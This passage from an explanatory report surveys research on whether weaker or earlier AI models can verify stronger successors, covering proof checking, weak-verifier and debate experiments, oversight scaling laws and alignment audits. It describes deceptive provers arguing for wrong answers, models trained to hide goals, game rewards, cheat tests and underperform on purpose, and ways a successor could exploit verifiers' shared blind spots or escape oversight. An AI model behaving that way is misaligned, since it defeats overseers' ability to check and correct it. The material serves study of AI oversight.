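The predecessor can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the decision to act for itself. The successor proposes an action and supplies a proof in T that it is good. The predecessor checks the proof and concludes by its own reasoning that the action is good, so it never needs to assume that everything T proves is true. In Weaver's distinction, this is approving one action rather than approving all future judgements. The proof could be a certificate or an interactive proof, and neither requires the successor to have good goals.

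The successor would be less useful because every action has to wait for a check. If each check took as long as the fastest check of the original Riemann proof, the predecessor could approve about 440 actions a day. Most proofs would be much shorter, but a successor that steers a vehicle or defends a network may have only milliseconds to act.

The successor would also have to give up everything it has good reason to believe but cannot prove. For example, it might judge from experience which compounds are worth testing as drugs, and be right nine times out of ten. T could at most prove that a test is a good bet under some statistical model, and the predecessor would have to accept the model. The successor also could not make full use of new axioms. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously, so a fact with a one-page proof in the successor's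 system might have no proof in T short enough to store.

Finally, a successor with different goals still chooses which proposals to make. If a thousand bridge designs are provably safe, it can propose the one that suits its own purposes, just as the mail server can choose an order that gives away secrets. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* suggests drawing up a menu of acceptable, fully determined behaviours and letting the system choose from it only once. That leaves the successor a single choice to exploit, but somebody has to design the menu. Alternatively, the predecessor could demand a proof that each proposal is the best available by the predecessor's standard. The successor would then have to prove that no other action scores higher. This is again a universal claim, and for any open-ended task it is probably much harder to prove than the action's safety.

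## Experiments with weaker models checking stronger ones

A trained successor will do much of its work without offering a proof, so its predecessor will often have to judge that work by reading it. Researchers have tested how well language models do this. No theorem limits how often such a verifier accepts something false, but experimenters can measure the rate when they know the right answers. The share of false answers the verifier accepts roughly corresponds to soundness error, and the share of true answers it accepts corresponds to completeness. Both are only averages over the test questions.

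### Judging a finished answer

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models mark one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, academic knowledge and everyday-language reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion weights, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The verifiers did not see the correct answers.

The verifiers accepted most correct answers, whichever model had written them, but how often they rejected wrong answers depended heavily on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong, so the strong models' errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones would overlook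 a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake.

Suppose a successor answers 80% of questions correctly, and its predecessor accepts 95% of the correct answers. If the predecessor rejects 68% of the wrong answers, about 92% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of them, that figure falls to about 82%, barely above the 80% without any check.

A better verifier did not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at marking answers. On hard mathematical problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some verifiers seem to have solved the problem themselves and compared results, which fails when the problem is too hard for the verifier. For answers from the strongest models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a filter than a model with seven billion weights. All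 these models are old by the standards of late 2026, though Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models also had more trouble detecting errors made by stronger models.

Models also have trouble recognising their own correct answers. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen had Llama 3.3 70B make 100 attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. At least one answer was right for 82.8% of the questions, but the most frequent answer was right for only 45.5%. They call the difference the generation-verification gap. This gap overstates what the model knows, because each question has four options and 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

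Weaver combines more than 30 individually poor verifiers, with accuracies between 43% and 62%. When at least 20 of them agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Weaver raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond to 72.1%. It estimates each verifier's reliability mainly from how often that verifier agrees with the others, which assumes that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. A successor that had learned which mistakes they share could give a false answer that they would all accept, and their agreement would make it look especially reliable.

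### Questioning the prover

A weak verifier might do better if it could ask questions, as in an interactive proof. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested this with a prover that answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. For up to twelve rounds, the verifier can accept, reject, or challenge the claim it doubts most. An answer counts as confirmed if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. A follow-up, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), counted how many of the prover's false and true answers passed.

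| Questions | Prover | Verifier | False answers confirmed | True answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

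On GPQA Diamond, both pairs in the table confirmed true answers far more often than false ones, though the earlier paper reports somewhat weaker results for the Claude pair than the follow-up does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of much harder specialist questions, the Claude pair confirmed false answers slightly more often than true ones, though the difference could be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. A predecessor that did this would be least critical of the work it understood least, which is likely to include its successor's most valuable work.

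In those runs the prover gave its best answer. To test a dishonest prover, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers to GPQA Diamond and told it to argue for wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false answers (6%). It accepted 18 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence had to stay convincing. Both rates are lower than the 15% for honest mistakes, perhaps because the honest mistakes came from questions that were hard for both models, while the lies covered every question. The test also covered only two prompted strategies, so it is weak evidence about a successor that has practised deceiving its predecessor.

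Zhang and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for a verifier who sometimes makes mistakes, but it requires a known minimum chance that each check exposes a false claim. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who checks requirements at random has a 1% chance per check of picking the broken one. If she carries out 90% of her checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 checks to keep her chance of accepting it below 5%. But if each of her mistakes led her to reject, a good schedule would have practically no chance of passing all 332. A fallible verifier therefore needs a few checks that are each likely to expose a false claim, such as Freivalds' test for matrix products. Haiku chose its own challenges, and nobody has established a minimum chance that each one exposes a false claim.

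### Training the prover and verifier together

Training could teach a verifier to ask better questions. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which one neural network learns to convince another, which learns to judge correctly. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models this way in 2024. The verifier became harder to mislead, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people with little time found the prover's solutions easier to check.

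Anil's version allows the prover only one message. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. The provers were GPT-4o, and the verifiers were the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The verifier had to decide whether a program did what its description required. Half the programs contained a hidden bug, typically a change of about seven characters.

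After eight rounds of training, verifiers that could question either one prover or two separated provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Part of this advantage came from training only on examples that the verifier had judged correctly, which reinforced the lone verifier's tendency to reject too much. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this, the lone verifier became much more accurate.

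Hammond and Adam-Day also counted the programs that a verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. A dishonest prover would look for such consistent errors, so this count is closer to a measure of soundness than average accuracy is. Most forms of interaction reduced the count, and in the original training two separated provers reduced it most. The count covers only the programs in the test. They warn that this kind of training also teaches powerful models to mislead weaker ones.

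### Debates before a weaker judge

In early experiments, the value of debate depended on what the judge could see. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) let debaters quote from a text that the judge could not read. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested weaker models as judges, including on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser, who had to defend a wrong answer half the time. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

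Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison with a single adviser fairer by having the stronger model argue for its own solution to a programming or logic problem rather than an assigned answer. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. In the debates, the judge also hears from a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that may agree or disagree with the solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot raise it by approving everything.

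The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested its objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also did much less checking of its own after reading a criticism, and treated it as evidence to summarise. Later rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's opening statement. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a predecessor could run the same test on itself before relying on debate.

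People may be better judges than weaker models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Those who judged a debate individually went from 41% correct to 58%, while those who heard a single adviser did not improve. Among AI judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The comparison somewhat favours people, because most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve.

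A predecessor might try to improve its judgement by consulting a panel of its own copies. In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, a member who alone held the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, while a member who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone members corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, most clearly when the panel had seven members. Adding more judges did not by itself make the verdicts significantly more accurate.

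### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight, then fitted lines relating the models' skill at each game to their general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots.

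| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success against a system 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. All four figures already assume the best possible number of intermediate steps, in which a model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

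A simple example shows how much intermediate models can help. Suppose overseers beat equally capable opponents ten times out of eleven, a 400-point advantage, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, they win half the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Smaller steps make each check more reliable, but every check has to succeed, because a model that wrongly passed one check could not be relied on to do the next one honestly. If opponents have the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best.

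Even a fairly reliable check would not protect a long chain of successors. If each generation has an independent 10% chance of a fatal failure, the chance of getting through seven generations without one is below one half. Engels and colleagues note that failures at different steps may be related, which could make the overall risk larger or smaller.

These experiments used simplified games in which the models were prompted to play the villain, and people could often spot the backdoors easily. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no better hidden. The percentages are therefore poor predictions for a real successor.

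### Looking for a planted goal

In all the studies above except two of the games, the experimenters could mark answers as right or wrong. To have a known right answer when testing for goals, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask auditors to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward system and conceal this. Three of four teams of people discovered the objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect its internal activity solved the same task 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

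In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests repeatable by producing 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or agreeing with users who are wrong. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden tendency. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

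With ordinary conversation alone, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which gave the target model many unfinished texts outside the usual chat format and collected the continuations, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity raised the success rate with some models and lowered it with others. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered model often admitted to faults it did not have. Access to the weights was less useful here than a good way of generating questions.

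Success also depended on how a model had acquired its tendency. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were easier to audit. The hardest models to audit had learned it from examples of the behaviour and then received training that penalised confessions. Averaged over the tools, Haiku succeeded in 22.2% of runs on these models, and no tool raised its success rate by more than about two percentage points. A predecessor would not have information about how its successor had acquired such a tendency.

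One planted tendency was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Haiku then tested how the model treated such people, and identified the tendency in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. Training had left a trace of the trigger, and it might leave a similar trace of a secret phrase unless the designer took care to remove it.

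Many failures came from not thinking of the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this was hard because there were so many possibilities, whereas testing whether evidence supported a hypothesis was easy. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. A tool pointed to features connected with programming contests, but Haiku still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A predecessor would face the same difficulty if it did not know how its successor's goals might be wrong.

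In several ways this test is easier than a predecessor's task. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is probably more capable than the model it audited, Llama 3.3 70B. It was told that there was something to find, and the success rates do not measure how often it would flag a model with nothing to find. Narrow training may also leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually. But Haiku was a small model with a limited budget for each investigation, and a stronger auditor might well find more. Access also matters, since in another 2025 contest, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

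### Earlier models assessing newer ones

In 2025 Anthropic was already using its auditing agents to help assess models such as Claude 4. Elasky and colleagues measured more directly how well a model can judge its successor. In one of their five pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 judged the newer Opus 4.6's solutions to logic puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2. On their own, Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%. Adding another copy of Opus 4.6 as a critic raised Opus 4.5's score as judge by 15.7 points, the largest gain of the five pairs. But this gain depended on Opus 4.6 pointing out faults in its own work, which it might not do if the question were whether to release it.

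Models that judge open-ended work may also be biased towards their own. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that models preferred their own output to better human work. If they also prefer work that resembles their own, a predecessor could favour a successor because their styles are similar, whatever the successor's goals.

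A weaker auditor may also be too lenient. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) had models of different sizes probe other models, which then received safety scores. Models that the researchers classed as safe got lower scores when the auditor was stronger. A successor could therefore look safer to its predecessor than to an auditor as capable as itself. With the strongest auditors, the safe models' scores were too close together to rank them.

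### Whether the gap closes as both sides improve

Today's predecessor models are better verifiers than those from 2024, but their successors also make subtler mistakes. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Whether verification gets easier as models improve depends on which effect is stronger, and the evidence is mixed.

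On a set of mathematical problems, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a generation-verification gap of 29.4 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 16.3 points for one with 70 billion. The larger model also had the smaller gap on GPQA Diamond, but lucky guesses inflated the smaller model's gap there. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separated true answers from false ones much better than the weaker Claude pair did. They also confirmed a slightly larger share of the false answers, so their completeness was better but there was no sign that their soundness was.

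Engels and colleagues found that general ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents in Mafia, debate and the wargame, but helped attackers more in the backdoor code game. If those trends continued, oversight would become easier in the first three games and harder in the fourth as a predecessor and successor improved together. The fourth game involves code, where AI companies already rely most on their models.

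Most of these comparisons keep the questions fixed while the models improve, but people will give a more capable successor harder work. Zhou and colleagues found that extra ability helped verifiers least on the hardest problems, so a predecessor could get steadily better at checking the old tasks without getting any better at checking the harder ones given to its successor.

The trend is even less clear for hidden goals, because the main AuditBench results come from only one auditor and one underlying target model. A better test would use auditors and targets of increasing ability, and goals that had developed in ordinary training. But researchers would first have to know those goals to score the auditors.
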